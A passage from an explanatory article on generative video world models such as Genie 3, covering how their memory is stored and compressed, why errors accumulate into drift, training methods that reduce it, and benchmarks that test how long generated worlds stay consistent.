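Another approach is to keep older frames in less detail. Neighbouring frames are nearly the same, so much of the cache is repetition. Yi and colleagues take three latent frames at a time, keep the first in full, and keep only a quarter of the tokens from the other two. They choose the tokens that least resemble the first frame, which tend to represent edges where the turning camera has uncovered something new, or moving things such as windmill blades. The three frames then take up the space of one and a half.

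On LingBot-World-Fast, this halving did not measurably worsen how well the model redrew a place. Cutting further, to only the first of the three frames, made the match worse because it removed the uncovered edges and the moving objects. In a fixed amount of space, six groups of frames at half size gave better results than three groups at full size, but nine groups at a third of their size were worse than either. A model with limited space apparently does better with more of its past in slightly less detail, up to a point.

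Researchers can also store every token but write its numbers less precisely. The figures above assume 16 bits per number, and *Quant VideoGen* reduces this to two. Two bits can distinguish at most four levels, and a single very large number in a group stretches the scale so far that the small ones all round to the same level. With ordinary two-bit rounding, LongCat-Video's score for keeping the main subject's appearance consistent fell from 95.5 to 70.6. *Quant VideoGen* avoids this by sorting similar tokens into groups, storing each group's average accurately, and rounding only the small differences from it. This kept the score at 94.1, with a cache about a seventh of the original size and less than 4% extra delay. The benefit depends on the model. In HY-WorldPlay, even ordinary rounding lowered the score by less than two points.

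A sevenfold saving would cut the illustrative 240 GB to about 34 GB, which fits on one data-centre chip. But the model would still have to compare every query with 1.3 million keys, so the saving would help much more with storage than with meeting the deadline. The computer's ordinary memory has plenty of room for the cache, but according to Yi and colleagues, fetching the data back to the chip currently takes too long for real-time generation.

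### Memory length against speed

To measure the trade-off, Yi and colleagues prepared 60 routes through different scenes, each returning at least once to a view the camera had already shown. They compared the pictures from the first and return visits with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. Identical images score 0. They tested each model with a sliding window, with its full history, and with their own method, which stores compressed old frames and fetches only those that match the current view. They measured speed at the end of each route, on four Nvidia H200 chips.

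| Model | What it can consult | Frames per second | Difference on return (LPIPS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LingBot-World-Fast | Sliding window | 5.05 | 0.581 |
| LingBot-World-Fast | Full history | 2.36 | 0.441 |
| LingBot-World-Fast | Selected, compressed history | 4.78 | 0.455 |
| Matrix-Game-2.0 | Sliding window | 18.87 | 0.594 |
| Matrix-Game-2.0 | Full history | 7.82 | 0.529 |
| Matrix-Game-2.0 | Selected, compressed history | 16.25 | 0.462 |

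In both models, the full history improved the match and cut the speed by more than half. Selecting from the history recovered most of the speed and kept most or all of the improvement. None of the scores is close to 0, so even a model with the full history redraws a place only approximately. Part of the difference may come from the camera, which might not return to exactly the same spot.

The results for Matrix-Game-2.0 suggest that memory is only part of the problem. The model did better with a selection of past frames than with its full history, which Yi and colleagues attribute to its training on short clips. Its later frames had deteriorated, so using the full history meant using damaged frames too. Yi and colleagues saw something similar in a few LingBot-World-Fast scenes and hypothesize that relevant frames can get lost among thousands of irrelevant ones.

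It is less clear whether the same bottleneck explains why Genie 3 forgets after a minute. *Quant VideoGen* cites Project Genie's original 60-second sessions as a sign that memory restricts even the leading systems, and *QuantWM* (2026), published in September, still calls the cache a central bottleneck for world models. The session limit is weak evidence, because a model with a sliding window can run for much longer than it can remember, and Google has since extended Genie 3's sessions to three minutes. The explanation reported from GDC is better evidence because it came from Google and was about consistency rather than session length.

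Genie 3 is also faster than every system in the table, despite its minute-long memory and a higher resolution than most open models. That would be hard to do on a handful of chips with a plain cache of the full history, so DeepMind must be using far more hardware per user than these experiments did, a more efficient way of storing the past, or both.

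## How small errors build up

Generated worlds would deteriorate even if the model had unlimited memory, because everything in that memory after the opening picture is the model's own output. A flaw in one frame becomes part of the input for the next, where the model may repeat it, exaggerate it or add another. As these errors build up, the world gradually departs from its earlier appearance or rules, which researchers call drift.

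Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that when a model works frame by frame, "inaccuracies tend to accumulate over time". DeepMind gives this as the reason interactive worlds are generally harder to generate than whole videos. Genie 2's worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds, according to a16z speedrun. Genie 3's worlds last longer, but DeepMind hasn't explained how.

### Real frames in training, generated frames in use

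A world model usually learns from recorded video. During training, it predicts the next frame from a series of real frames, and its prediction is compared with the recorded frame. The next prediction also starts from real frames, so the model's mistakes never become part of its input. This is called teacher forcing. It is like teaching someone to drive by putting the car back in the middle of the lane every second. The learner gets good at driving from the middle of the lane but never practises steering back to it.

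Once a user is exploring a world, nothing corrects the model's mistakes. If the model draws the red door from the earlier example slightly too bright, nothing marks the change as an error, so the next step treats the bright door as the real one. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* points out that a person can check a mistaken belief against the outside world, but a generated world has nothing outside itself to check against. The mismatch between real histories in training and generated ones in use is called exposure bias.

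Chatbots also learn by teacher forcing, yet they can write pages of coherent text. In *Diffusion Forcing*, Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024) observe that the instability mainly affects continuous data such as video, rather than text or video compressed into a fixed set of codes. This is probably because choosing from a fixed set rounds away small errors. A chatbot picks each token from a list, so a slightly wrong prediction often still yields the right word. A shade of red in a video frame can be wrong by any amount, however small, and the error carries over into the next frame.

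### A simple model of accumulation

A short formula shows why tiny errors matter so much:

eₜ₊₁ = (1 + λ)eₜ + b, with e₀ = 0

Here eₜ is the total error in frame t, and b is the new error that each frame adds. The model slightly exaggerates errors already in its input if λ is positive, copies them unchanged if λ is zero, and partly corrects them if λ is negative. Unless λ is zero, the error after t frames is b((1 + λ)ᵗ − 1)/λ. The table applies this at 24 frames per second.

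| Time in the world | Frames | λ = 0.002 | λ = 0 | λ = −0.002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 240 | 308b | 240b | 191b |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 8,380b | 1,440b | 472b |
| 3 minutes | 4,320 | 2.8 million b | 4,320b | just under 500b |

After ten seconds, a user would struggle to tell the three models apart. After a minute, the first model's error is about 27 times its ten-second value, while the last model's error is approaching a ceiling of 500b. These two models differ only in whether each frame makes the existing error 0.2% larger or 0.2% smaller. Halving b would halve every error in the table, but over a long session this would help much less than pushing λ below zero.

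These values illustrate the principle and are not measurements of Genie. A real picture can go wrong in millions of ways, and its errors can't grow forever as they do in the first model. But *TokenTrim* (2026) describes a similar pattern in autoregressive video, where early errors grow linearly or exponentially, as in the columns for λ = 0 and λ = 0.002 respectively.

There is also some evidence for the assumption behind the constant b, that the errors push in a consistent direction. *LongForcing* (2026), from researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, tracked the average values of the compressed frames in 20 generated videos. The values moved further from their starting point as the videos went on and tended to move the same way in all 20, whereas errors in random directions would partly cancel out.

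The same paper gives a version of the formula for the chance that a world is visibly degraded. Suppose that in each short stretch of video, 1% of good worlds go bad and 4% of bad worlds recover. The share of bad worlds then rises towards 20% and levels off, because at 20% as many worlds recover as go bad. If bad worlds never recovered, every world would eventually go bad, however rare new damage was.

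### What drift looks like

A change in colour is often the easiest sign to spot. Colours can wash out, but in published comparisons they more often become garish. In *Self Forcing*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) show that the saturation of videos from a rival model, CausVid, rises as the video goes on. They describe over-sharpening as another common symptom. *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) also finds excessive sharpness and saturation in Kling, a commercial video generator.

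Shapes and objects also change. In *WorldProbe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent steer ten open world models through more than 1,600 sessions of up to three minutes. Objects deformed, broke apart, vanished or multiplied. Some stationary objects moved with the camera, and some scenes repeated structures that should have appeared only once or turned into unrelated places. Single frames often still looked plausible. Scores for geometry, intact objects and scene richness fell more consistently than those for picture quality, so measuring sharpness alone would miss much of the damage.

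A world's rules can drift too. A key that moved the character forward may stop working properly, or things may happen that no action caused. *ABot-World-0* (2026) lists stalled movement, a collapse to a still picture, falling quality and characters who change identity among the typical symptoms.

*StableWorld* (2026) found that videos that stayed in one scene often collapsed because small differences between frames accumulated, while videos that changed scene frequently rarely did. A new scene probably gives the model frames with fewer errors to copy. Collapse within a single scene is a problem for games, where a player may spend several minutes in one room.

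Genie 3 also drifts, though apparently less than its open rivals. On WorldRoamBench, a benchmark that includes 60-second sessions, *LongForcing* reports appearance-drift scores of 32.08 for Genie 3 and 31.93 for its own model, where lower is better. The scores are close because they also penalise models that don't respond properly to the controls, and Genie 3's control rate was 80%, against 88% for the other model. Without that penalty, the scores work out at about 15 for Genie 3 and 23 for the *LongForcing* model.

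### Adding noise to the past

The first remedies kept the real frames in training but damaged them on purpose. The best-known early example is GameNGen, which simulated *Doom*. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues describe it in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024). They first trained an agent to play the game and recorded its sessions, then retrained Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to predict the next frame from the last 64 frames and actions, a little over three seconds of play.

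During training they added random amounts of noise to those past frames and told the network how much. The network therefore learned to allow for faults in its input and to restore details when it drew the next frame. The noise was meant to lower λ in the formula. Quality fell quickly after 10 to 20 frames (up to one second) without the noise, but with it the game stayed stable for many minutes, at 320 × 240 pixels and 20 frames per second on a single TPU.

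Valevski and colleagues measured picture quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares a generated picture with the correct one pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is calculated from the mean squared difference between corresponding pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. Higher is better. GameNGen scored 29.43 decibels, similar to a heavily compressed JPEG, which means that a typical pixel was off by about 9 steps out of 255.

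That score is for one frame predicted from real history, so it doesn't measure drift. In a separate test on recordings of people playing, PSNR fell from 25.06 for the first frame to 19.02 after the model had run on its own output for three seconds. This fall doesn't prove that the pictures had deteriorated, because the simulated player moved at a slightly different speed from the real one. The two soon saw different parts of the level, which lowers PSNR even when the generated picture is perfect.

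Valevski and colleagues asked ten people to pick out the real game from pairs of short clips. The raters were right 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips. With three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of continuous play, they were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the pictures had not visibly decayed, but much weaker evidence that the game still worked, since a three-second clip can't show whether a monster has disappeared from the next room. The researchers themselves could often identify the real game after a few seconds.

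Some of the remaining failures came from guesswork. If a player kept shooting at nothing, GameNGen might create an enemy, because the agent in its training data usually fired when enemies were present. Health and ammunition counts lasted longer because they were on the screen in every frame. This doesn't fit well with heise online's claim that the model forgot how much ammunition the player had.

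Chen and colleagues published Diffusion Forcing a month before GameNGen. Their method gives every frame in a training clip its own random noise level, so the network learns to denoise a frame whether the earlier ones are clean or noisy. When it generates a video, the system labels the finished frames as slightly noisy, and the network relies on them a little less. Trained on videos of *Minecraft* and of DMLab, a 3D environment for training agents, the network generated around 1,000 frames without collapsing, while versions of it trained in two older ways broke down quickly. The network was small, and Chen and colleagues expected higher resolutions to need a large transformer.

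Both methods share a weakness. Training with random noise only partly prepares a model for its own mistakes, because the noise looks like static, while the mistakes look like a door that is too red or a wall that bends.

### Practising on generated frames

Self Forcing deals with this by having the model practise on its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues started from the small version of Wan, which makes five-second clips at 832 × 480 pixels, and first retrained it to use only earlier frames. In the main stage of training, the model generates a whole clip as it would in use, basing each new part on the parts it has already made.

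A generated clip is hard to judge because it has no real counterpart, so training compares it with convincing video in general. The usual method adds noise to the clip and passes it to two diffusion models. One is a large, fully trained video generator, called the teacher. The other keeps learning from the clips currently produced by the model being trained, called the student. The difference between how the two models would remove the noise shows how the student's videos depart from the kind the teacher generates, and training adjusts the student to reduce that difference. Because the teacher evaluates the whole clip, training penalizes early flaws that spoil the ending.

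A training run took only about an hour and a half on 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, even though every training clip was generated in sequence. The student removes noise in four steps instead of dozens, and training sends corrections back through only one of those steps, picked at random.

The best evidence that this reduces accumulation comes from comparing step sizes. The model can generate either three compressed frames at a time or one. Generating one at a time takes three times as many steps for the same clip, so errors have more chances to feed back. The scores below are from VBench, a benchmark that rates generated videos out of 100 for quality and for how well they match the prompt.

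| Training method | Three frames at a time | One frame at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher forcing | 83.58 | 80.34 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 82.95 | 77.24 |
| Self Forcing | 84.31 | 84.26 |

Self Forcing lost almost nothing from the extra steps. It also ran at 17 frames per second on one H100. Nvidia has since applied the method to a simulator for self-driving cars, described in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026).

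A five-second training clip is still much shorter than a session of several minutes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality falls in videos much longer than the training clips, and *Rolling Forcing* (2025) calls the accumulation of errors beyond that length severe. Huang's team also found that videos flickered badly once a sliding window dropped the opening frame, because that frame had always been in view during training. They fixed this by hiding the first frames from the model while it learned to generate the last ones.

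Exposure bias can't account for all of the damage. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that colour shifts and blurring have appeared even in models trained on their own output.

### Longer runs in 2026

*LongForcing* has the student generate about 20 seconds during training instead of five, and uses a teacher trained to judge the whole 20 seconds together. The paper illustrates the reason with films of three frames, each either light (0) or dark (1). One studio makes only 000, 011, 101 and 110, and another makes only 001, 010, 100 and 111. A judge who sees two neighbouring frames at a time will find the same four pairs equally often in both studios' films, and so can't tell the studios apart, even though they have no film in common. Similarly, a teacher that sees only short stretches can approve every stretch of a video that is wrong as a whole.

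After 59 seconds, the longer rehearsal had cut the drift score, which is based on signs such as garish and clipped colours, from 67.46 to 31.91. Human raters preferred the result in 72% of comparisons and the version with five-second rehearsals in 16%. In a 60-second test of interactive worlds, strict accuracy in following the controls rose from 43% to 85%. But training on ten seconds gave a lower overall score for following actions than training on five.

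*Rollout-Marginal Distillation for Long-Horizon Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach. The student still builds on its own history, but the teacher evaluates each short chunk separately, on the reasoning that a teacher also given a damaged history tends to accept the same damage in the new chunk. The model was trained on five-second clips and kept its picture quality for 500 seconds.

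The two papers disagree less than they seem to. A teacher model that processes one chunk at a time can detect that a door's color is garish, but not that the door was blue a minute earlier. Judging chunks separately may therefore be the better fix for declining image quality, while keeping a long video consistent requires a teacher model that processes more of it at once.

*AlayaWorld* (2026) surveys the field and describes two other training methods. Stable Video Infinity reuses a model's own errors as training material, and Helios trains on histories with artificial drift. *Cycle-World* (2026) adds a second network that predicts backwards in time and corrects the video during generation. It was tested on 60-second videos.

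| Method | What it generated | How long it ran | What still went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GameNGen (2024) | *Doom*, 320 × 240, 20 frames per second | Clips judged after 5–10 minutes | About three seconds of history; invented enemies |
| Diffusion Forcing (2024) | *Minecraft* and DMLab | About 1,000 frames | Tested only on a small network |
| Self Forcing (2025) | Video from text, 832 × 480, 17 frames per second | Trained on 5 seconds | Quality fell well beyond that length |
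| *LongForcing* (2026) | Video from text, 832 × 480, and interactive worlds | Measured for about 60 seconds; sampled for up to 24 hours | Less drift, but still some |
| Rollout-Marginal Distillation (2026) | Autoregressive video | 500 seconds | No extra memory of earlier scenes |
| SolarWM (2026) | A world seen from a moving camera | 1 hour | Fixed prompt and camera path |

The longest times in the table are the least informative. *LongForcing* shows only occasional snapshots of its 24-hour runs and reports no scores for them. *SolarWM* (2026) also shows only scattered frames from its hour-long run, and its camera followed a route fixed in advance, so no user could do anything unexpected. *ABot-World-0* has "infinite interactive world rollout" in its title, but in independent tests by Wang and colleagues, its picture quality fell faster than that of any other model, at a rate equivalent to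 a third of the full scale per minute.

A video can also score well for stability because little happens in it. *LongForcing* compares four models on 30-second videos, measuring how well the main subject keeps its appearance and how much movement each video contains. The ranking for movement is exactly the reverse of the ranking for appearance. A consistency score without a measure of motion can therefore mislead anyone who wants a lively game world.

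### Sharp pictures, forgotten rooms

Drift and forgetting are separate failures. A model may drift even with every frame available, drawing the right room in the wrong colours. If it has forgotten the place, it may instead draw a flawless picture of the wrong room.

GameNGen showed early on that stability depends little on memory. Valevski and colleagues trained versions with different lengths of history and found that increasing it from two frames to 64 raised PSNR only from 22.03 to 22.36. The model stayed stable for minutes with three seconds of history because it had learned to correct errors in its recent frames, which doesn't require knowing what happened a minute ago. Rollout-Marginal Distillation is a stronger example because it produced 500 seconds of good pictures with a plain sliding window, without permanent frames or added memory.

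*WorldProbe* found that poor memory and declining quality do not always occur together. AlayaWorld scored highest of the ten models for redrawing places it had already shown, yet its content scores fell fastest, by the equivalent of more than five points out of ten per minute. LingBot-World had the worst memory score, but its content scores fell at less than a third of that rate. Newer models generally held their quality for longer, but their memory was still weak. When the camera returned to a place from a new direction, the models frequently drew something incompatible with the earlier view, and sometimes an entirely different scene.

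If Google is right that memory causes Genie 3's one-minute limit, eliminating drift would keep the images clean for longer but leave the limit roughly unchanged.

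## How long Genie 3's worlds last and how consistency is measured

The minute that Google gave at GDC is one of several durations published for the Genie models, and they measure different things.

The confusion starts with Genie 2. Parker-Holder and colleagues wrote in DeepMind's December 2024 announcement that its worlds could stay consistent for up to a minute, but most of their examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. They didn't say how long Genie 2 could remember places that had left the view. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) puts that memory at around 10 seconds.

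| Model or product | Duration | Who stated it | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genie 2 | Up to a minute; most examples 10–20 seconds | Parker-Holder and colleagues, December 2024 | How long a world stays consistent |
| Genie 2 | About 10 seconds | TechTalks, August 2025 | Memory of places out of view |
| Genie 3 | "A few minutes" | Parker-Holder and Fruchter, August 2025 | How long a world stays largely consistent |
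| Genie 3 | Up to one minute | Parker-Holder and Fruchter, August 2025 | Visual memory |
| Project Genie | 60 seconds | Rivas and colleagues, January 2026 | Session limit |
| Genie 3 | About a minute | Google at GDC, March 2026, according to WN Hub | Time until inconsistencies begin |

*Get started with Project Genie*, Google's help page for subscribers, still listed a 60-second session limit in late October 2026, a few weeks before Google raised the limit to three minutes.

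The GDC figure is shorter than "a few minutes", but both can be true. DeepMind's phrase "largely consistent" allows for some mistakes, and the GDC figure marks when they begin. It also matches the length of the visual memory described in the August announcement, so Google was probably describing a known limit in less flattering terms.

Google DeepMind's product page still listed the longer figure in March 2026, the month of the talk, but companies don't always keep such pages up to date.

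### Conflicting press reports

The headline of TweakTown's *Genie 3's AI-generated worlds fall apart after a few minutes, Google admits* (2026) contradicts the article, which says that the worlds run smoothly for the first minute and then essentially fall apart. The other outlets that relied on Game File's report also say one minute, so the headline is probably imprecise.

The reports also disagree about which model's worlds lasted only seconds. TechSpot says it was the initial release of Genie 3, while WN Hub says it was earlier prototypes. Ground News's summary says that "the world model" could manage only a few seconds "months earlier", which could mean either. Wording like this may have started the confusion.

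TechSpot's version doesn't fit the evidence, because DeepMind's August 2025 announcement included recordings of real-time sessions, one of which shows the Greek temple whose trees stayed the same over 40 seconds. WN Hub's version is more plausible. Genie 1's 1.6-second memory would match "a few seconds", but DeepMind published that model two years before the talk. An unreleased prototype of Genie 3 fits the wording better, although none of these reports identifies one.

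DeepMind says Genie 3's worlds stay consistent for several minutes and its memory lasts one minute. TechTalks confused the two figures in August 2025, when it wrote that Genie 3 had extended its memory to several minutes. Comparisons with Genie 4 can also mix up durations. *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (虎嗅网, 2026) says the new model stays coherent for two minutes, twice as long as the Genie 3 trial product, but the trial's 60 seconds were a limit on session length.

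### Hands-on tests of Project Genie

Jay Peters tried the product before its launch and wrote about it in The Verge's *Google’s AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs* (29 January 2026). The worlds he explored included Rollerball, a ready-made world in which a blue ball leaves a trail of paint as it rolls across a white landscape. Google Labs' *Interactive worlds. Generated in real-time* presents the paint world as a test of whether the model remembers the user's actions, and suggests footprints in the snow as a similar test in another world.

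Paint is a good way to test consistency. A model can redraw a plausible forest from the prompt and what it learned about forests in training, but it needs the session's history to reproduce where a user has rolled a ball.

Peters found that paint was sometimes missing from places where he had already rolled, and that at other times the ball stopped leaving paint. The missing paint suggests a failure of memory, while the second fault is a failure to follow the world's rules. Both happened within a 60-second session. DeepMind says Genie 3 can recall a user's changes for "up to a minute", which does not promise that every change will last that long.

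In a second world, Backyard Racetrack, part of the track turned into grass near the end of the session. Peters also made an imitation of a *Zelda* game, in which a second copy of the hero briefly appeared. He felt he couldn't trust the worlds to stay the same from one moment to the next.

The controls bothered Peters at least as much. He found the lag worse than the lag he sometimes gets in cloud gaming, where a distant computer runs the game and streams the picture. He suspected his office's poor Wi-Fi, but the lag persisted when he moved closer to the router. Google acknowledges on its help page that there is a delay between the controls and the resulting action, so his Wi-Fi was probably not the only cause. Occasionally he could move the camera but not the character. In a follow-up column, *AI can’t make good video game worlds yet* (Peters, 2026), he also complained of silent worlds and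 sloppy physics.

Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026) describes a different sort of test. The writer uploaded one of Dorothea Lange's 1930s photographs of migrant workers, entered the scene and turned round to see what lay behind the camera. The model had filled in a dusty landscape that suited the picture. The lighting, buildings and period details held together for about thirty seconds. Then the textures softened and the shapes blurred, which sounds more like drift than forgetting.

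According to Google's help page, streams sometimes get darker over time, and characters may run backwards until the user presses the space bar. These problems seem to conflict with the claim on Google DeepMind's product page that environments can handle sustained interaction "without degrading".

Starling Lab mentions that users can go back into a world after the timer runs out. According to the help page, the product then generates the world again from the same prompts, and the result may be different. A user who finds a cave behind a waterfall can save a video of it, but the cave may not be there on the next visit.

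These accounts show that visible failures can occur within a minute, but not how often they do, because each writer tried only some worlds and none recorded a fixed set of routes. PC Gamer's *Google's new AI 'world model' has seemingly spooked videogame investors* also mentions a demonstration that lost continuity, but it cites The Verge rather than reporting a new test.

### Walking away and coming back

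Researchers usually test memory by steering the camera away from a place, bringing it back and comparing the two views. *LoopBench*, a set of such routes in *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026), uses the frames from the first visit as the reference for the second. The simplest route goes from A to B and back to A. Harder ones pass through more places before returning, stay away for longer, or visit the same place several times. In other tests, the camera stays at A and turns by 90, 180 or 360 degrees.

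The easiest way to score an out-and-back route is to compare frames that are equally far from the video's midpoint. In a 20-second video at 24 frames per second, frame 100 should match frame 380. *iWorld-Bench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison pixel by pixel in its memory test. The benchmark covers 14 models, but not Genie 3. *MIND* (2026) also has the camera return to earlier places, in both first-person and third-person views.

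Folding the video works only if the model follows the controls accurately. If the camera turns left at 30 degrees per second for three seconds, then right at 28 degrees per second for three more, it ends up six degrees from where it started. Even if the model reproduces a door perfectly, the door will be in a different part of the picture, and a pixel comparison will count this as forgetting.

*DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) reduces the problem by finding frames that show the same location and comparing them using a network trained to recognise places from different angles. It also warns that a slow camera can cause the opposite error, a high similarity score without any real memory. If the camera hardly moves, the frames all look alike, so even a model that doesn't respond to the controls can score well.

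The shape of the route also affects what a test measures. *R2M-Bench* (2026) combines 100 starting scenes with three routes, for 300 tests. One route goes out and back, one mixes movement with turning so that the camera sees the place from another angle, and one follows a closed loop. The closed loop tests whether the whole world's layout fits together. For example, if the user walks round a block of houses, the last corner should lead back to the first street.

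In *WorldProbe*, Wang and colleagues measure consistency without using fixed routes. Their software estimates the camera's path from the finished video and picks up to five places that the camera saw more than once. For each place, it selects up to eight frames taken from similar positions at least eight seconds apart. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, then rates from 0 to 10 how well the frames agree in scene, layout, objects and texture. On simple out-and-back routes, the generated worlds often kept the rough shape of a place but lost its texture.

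All of these tests have trouble separating forgetting from drift, since a model's earlier frames may already be damaged when the camera returns. *SceneMemBench* (2026) uses 600 recorded camera paths through 33 static scenes built in the Unreal game engine. The model receives a clean recording of the earlier part of a path and generates the rest, which is compared with the correct view from the engine. This isolates memory better but is less realistic, because in a user's session the model has to work from its own imperfect frames. *SceneMemBench* also includes 60 cases in which the model generates everything from an opening picture.

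### Counting objects and testing rules

Two views can match well overall while an important detail is wrong. If a kitchen had three chairs before the user turned away and has four afterwards, most of the pixels may still agree. Counting the chairs catches this error but would miss a chair that changed from red to blue.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends testing four properties separately: smoothness from one moment to the next, agreement between viewpoints, the lasting identity of objects, and changes that follow consistent rules. The last two matter a great deal in a game, where a player might overlook a cloud that changes shape but not a key that disappears from an inventory.

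Wang and colleagues give a vision-language model frames sampled from the whole session and a summary of the controls. The model rates how objects and scenes develop, whether events are physically plausible, and whether outcomes follow from the actions. These ratings cover more than a count can, but they depend on another AI model's judgement.

Physics tests set up situations with a known outcome. A character who walks into a wall should stop, a shadow should point away from the light, and someone who steps off a ledge should fall. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) includes 147 such cases, each lasting 60 seconds. The largest group, with 58 cases, checks whether the camera or character passes through solid objects.

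### An outside test that includes Genie 3

*WorldRoamBench* is the most useful of these benchmarks for judging Genie 3, because Xu and colleagues tested the model alongside eleven others. Its 1,006 cases last 10 to 60 seconds, and 211 of them test memory. In the memory cases, the user makes a series of movements and then reverses them exactly, for example by walking forward and turning left, then turning right and walking backward.

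Their method for scoring a scene doesn't require the camera to return to exactly the same spot. It splits the video where the camera turns back, reconstructs each half as a cloud of points in three dimensions, and aligns the two clouds. It then compares them in both directions:

retention = min(1, s₁ / d₁₂)

anti-hallucination = min(1, s₂ / d₂₁)

memory = 2 × retention × anti-hallucination / (retention + anti-hallucination)

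Here d₁₂ is the average distance from a point in the first cloud to the nearest point in the second, and d₂₁ is the same distance measured the other way. The values s₁ and s₂ measure how finely each cloud samples the scene. Without them, a coarse reconstruction of a distant mountain would make the model's memory look worse than a fine reconstruction of a room would.

Suppose both clouds have a spacing of 2 centimetres, and a tree from the outward journey is missing on the way back. The tree's points have no close match, which raises d₁₂ to, say, 4 centimetres and cuts retention to 0.5. If the model has added nothing new, d₂₁ stays at 2 centimetres and anti-hallucination is 1, giving a memory score of 0.67. An invented tree would lower anti-hallucination instead.

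Genie 3 had the best first-person memory score of the twelve models, 72.09 out of 100. Lyra 2.0, an open model from Nvidia, came second with 66.49. The scores by length of session are more informative:

| Model | Up to 15 seconds | 15–30 seconds | 30–60 seconds | Decline from shortest to longest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genie 3 | 80.10 | 72.21 | 61.84 | 22.8% |
| Lyra 2.0 | 73.72 | 69.52 | 53.91 | 26.9% |
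| Happy Oyster | 67.06 | 62.72 | 41.32 | 38.4% |
| HY-World 1.5 | 77.23 | 67.58 | 38.10 | 50.7% |

Tencent's HY-World 1.5 was less than three points behind Genie 3 in the shortest sessions and almost 24 points behind in the longest. Most of that difference would not have shown up in a benchmark of ten-second clips.

The table also suggests that Genie 3's memory is imperfect even within a minute. On a 60-second out-and-back route, the model has to remember the opening view for the full minute, but a view from second 25 reappears at second 35, and the average gap is 30 seconds. Genie 3 therefore lost almost a quarter of its score in sessions that lay entirely within its stated memory. This is consistent with Peters's missing paint, but the figures can't be read as a measure of forgetting alone, because some of the loss may come from drift, which can also distort the reconstructed shapes.

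Genie 3 also led in first-person physics, scoring 66.67 against 51.52 for Lyra 2.0, the best open model. The gap was much wider in mechanics (collisions, solid objects, deformation and gravity), where Genie 3 scored 61.50 and no open model reached 8. However, Xu and colleagues exclude sessions without usable movement before scoring physics, so the models' scores don't all come from the same cases.

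Genie 3 was weakest at control. The movement in its first-person videos exactly matched the commanded keys only 62% of the time, compared with about 91% for Lyra 2.0. Yet it scored 88.83 for the overall shape of its path, slightly better than Lyra. Xu and colleagues explain that delays and later overcorrections can cancel out over a whole route, which would be consistent with the lag Peters noticed.

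Genie 3 had the smallest drift in aesthetic appeal but the second-largest in technical quality, which covers faults such as blur and noise. Its worst three seconds scored about 26% below its best three. According to Google's help page, streaming quality can fall when the servers are busy, which may have caused some of the drop.

Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Happy Oyster, one of the tested rivals, so the results call for caution. Genie 3 still came first overall in first-person view, with 70.32 to Happy Oyster's 68.53. In third-person view, Happy Oyster won by 70.66 to 61.86. The third-person score multiplies each model's average by the share of sessions in which the software could continuously track the character, which was 96% for Happy Oyster and 84% for Genie 3. This adjustment is reasonable, since a character who vanishes spoils a game, but without it Genie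 3 would have led by about half a point.

*Hy-Nomas* (2026) also compares Genie 3 with other models, including the one it introduces. Its 280 cases cover typed events, camera movement, mixtures of the two, and spatial memory. Three people judge which video in each pair is better. These judgments can rank models, but they don't measure how many seconds a world lasts. The test's designers also developed one of the competing models.

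### Beyond the first minute

*WorldProbe* allows sessions of up to three minutes, long enough to test DeepMind's larger claim, but Genie 3 isn't one of the ten models it tests. Wang and colleagues had to modify the models' software so that their agent could send new commands during generation, and outsiders can make such changes only if the code is published.

Even there, sessions averaged about 40 to 60 seconds depending on the model, and no more than 27% of any model's sessions lasted over a minute. LingBot-World lost about 1.6 points out of ten in content quality per minute, while its successor lost about 0.9 and started from a higher average.

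None of these benchmarks measures Genie 3 beyond 60 seconds, and until November 2026 Project Genie's session limit prevented subscribers from doing so. DeepMind's claim of several minutes therefore rests on its own account and selected recordings, and the GDC figure also comes from Google. *WorldRoamBench* supports the view that Genie 3 remembers places better than its rivals over shorter periods, but it can't show when a world stops being usable. With three-minute sessions, an outsider could now test this independently by leaving a distinctive object behind, returning after 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and recording how often it is still there.

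## Methods that make generated worlds last longer

A generated world lasts longer if the model degrades it less or retains more of it. Self Forcing and the other training methods described earlier reduce the degradation. Most of the remaining work is on memory, where the main obstacle is the space it takes up. In the earlier illustration, the keys and values for one minute of video took up about 240 GB. A sliding window saves space, but only by discarding the keys and values of older frames.

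Researchers have tried several compromises. A system can save old frames as pictures and fetch the few that match the current view. It can also build a 3D map of the scene alongside the video model, compress the whole past into a summary of fixed size, or have a language model keep track of events in words. The table gives a rough size for one minute of 720p video at 24 frames per second, with the same small network as before.

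| What the system keeps | Calculation | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keys and values of every token | As before | about 240 GB |
| Old frames as uncompressed pictures | 1,440 frames × 1280 × 720 pixels × 3 bytes | about 4 GB |
| A 3D map | 10 million coloured points × 15 bytes | 150 MB |
| A fixed-size summary | 25 picture regions × 30 layers × 1,536 channels × 16 numbers × 2 bytes | about 37 MB |
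| A language model's notes | 1,000 words × 6 bytes | about 6 kB |

The numbers of points, regions and words are invented for the example, and those in a real system could be ten times larger or smaller. Even so, the notes are about 40 million times smaller than the full cache. Each method saves space by leaving something out, and tends to fail when the user goes back to what it left out.

### Fetching old frames by camera position

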